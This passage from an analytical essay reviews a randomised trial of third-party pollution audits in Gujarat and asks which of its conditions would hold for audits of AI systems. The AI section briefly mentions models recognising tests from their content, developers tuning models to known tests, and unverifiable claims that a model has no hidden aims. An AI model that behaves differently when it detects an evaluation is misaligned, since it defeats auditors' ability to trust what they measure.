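| Nobody routinely repeated the measurements | Engineers repeated a random 20% without warning | An auditor who invents readings risks discovery |
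| Accuracy earned nothing extra | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Honest measurement pays better |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could accept a higher fee and still invent their readings if nobody checked. Backchecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that hire them. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

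The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the difference came from the circumstances they worked in rather than their skill or character.

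The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus may have had its own effect, but this is a comparison over time rather than between randomly assigned groups.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers kept those readings because they had reasons to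 think they were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This seems to be because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and a plant that halves its pollution from 12 times the limit to six times still breaks the law. The regulator was also harshest on the dirtiest plants. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

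This trial shows that audits can be nearly worthless when the audited company controls the auditor, and that fixing this can change how the company behaves. Every plant in the trial was supposed to have an audit, so it compared better audits with worse ones and doesn't show what auditing achieves compared with no auditing.

A companion experiment suggests that more checking isn't enough by itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They suspect that the extra inspections were poorly targeted because the regulator had to assign them at random. An earlier version of the study reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for violations, but that the results were weaker for more consequential outcomes. Process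 indicators, such as the number of inspections and citations, would therefore have made the program look very successful.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But as of 2019, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Repeating the measurements is how invented readings are caught, so the trial's results may not apply to the version the state adopted. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment, but leave auditors' pay to later guidelines.

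### Whether the conditions hold for AI

These results are a useful guide to AI audits only where the conditions that made them possible also hold.

Auditors and engineers in Gujarat had an agreed standard, since both measured particulates against the same limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI has comparable limits for simple things such as availability. For fairness, someone first has to choose between conflicting measures, and there is no accepted limit for the risk that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. A company can set its own limit, but it might choose one that is easy to meet.

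The engineers could check an audit against a true value by taking another sample from the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks. In one respect AI is easier to check, because an auditor can run a saved copy of a model on exactly the same inputs, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But a repeat run only confirms what the model did. It doesn't show whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, and nobody can observe the true risk of a catastrophe.

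Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day. Unannounced backchecks dealt with this problem, but they would work less well on an AI model that can recognise a test from its content.

Improvements made after an audit may not last as long in AI as in other fields, because the system itself can change. A factory will probably have the same boiler next year, and a doctor who learns to prescribe fewer antibiotics can keep doing so with later patients. But an AI supplier can replace a model overnight, and a repair to the old model may not carry over to the new one. Companies that control which model version they use are in a better position, provided they re-test after every update.

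Doctors can change how they prescribe after reading their audit results, but a deployed AI model generally doesn't learn from its audit report, so the feedback has to go to the people who build or run it. The healthcare trials suggest giving each team the results for its own model, next to those of the company's best model, with specific repairs to make. A company-wide average would probably achieve less. This is an analogy, and no trial cited here has tested this kind of feedback on AI teams.

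Audits need **someone able to act** on the findings. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants. New York City's fines for breaking its hiring-tool law are small, and the city waits for complaints before it acts. Many Indian regulators are also weak. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. It quotes a former head of one board, who warns that auditors' information is useful only if the authorities act on it. Inside a company, this condition is met if the people who receive the findings can stop the system and aren't afraid to.

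Some of a hiring tool's indicators could meet all five conditions if the tool runs on the company's own model, has a written limit on errors, and has a manager who can switch it off. A frontier developer's claim that its model has no hidden aims fails at least the first two conditions.

### Reasons to expect more, or less, from AI audits

AI audits could plausibly work better than feedback to doctors. A developer can change all of a model's later decisions by repairing it once, whereas a hospital has to persuade each doctor separately, and some will ignore or forget the advice. Repeating a test on software also takes little work, so a company could backcheck far more than 20% of its auditors' work. Finally, many AI systems have had little scrutiny, which leaves more room for improvement, and the healthcare trials found larger gains where performance started low.

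The improvement in face-analysis software after a public audit fits this argument. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by far more than 6.2 points at all three companies named in the audit, though the whole drop can't be attributed to the audit.

These results may not carry over to AI. Retraining a model to fix one fault can create another, whereas persuading a doctor to prescribe fewer antibiotics is unlikely to make that doctor worse at reading X-rays. Developers can also tune a model to a known test more easily than a factory can rebuild its chimneys to pass one. The gains in healthcare came from people who mostly had no financial reason to resist, but a company may lose money by withdrawing a profitable AI tool.

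The Gujarat trial raises a concern about internal audits, because an employer chooses and pays its internal auditors, just as the plants did under the old system, even if a board protects the auditors from individual managers. Internal auditors don't have to compete for clients by being lenient, so their reports may be much more honest than those in Gujarat, but confirming that would take outside backchecks.

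It seems reasonable to guess that audits would bring small average gains to AI systems that meet the five conditions, with many audits achieving nothing and a few achieving a lot. The 6.2-point figure is not a forecast of these gains, because it measures a different activity on different subjects. The trials offer little basis for estimating the effect on systems that fail the conditions.

Companies could replace the guess with a measurement. One that has 40 similar AI tools could audit a random 20 this year and the other 20 next year, and compare their error rates before the second round starts. It would need luck to learn much alone, however. If the tools' error rates typically change by about 10 percentage points a year for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the comparison is

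$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 3.2$$

Even if audits cut errors by 6.2 points, such a trial would miss the effect about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 41 tools in each group, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.
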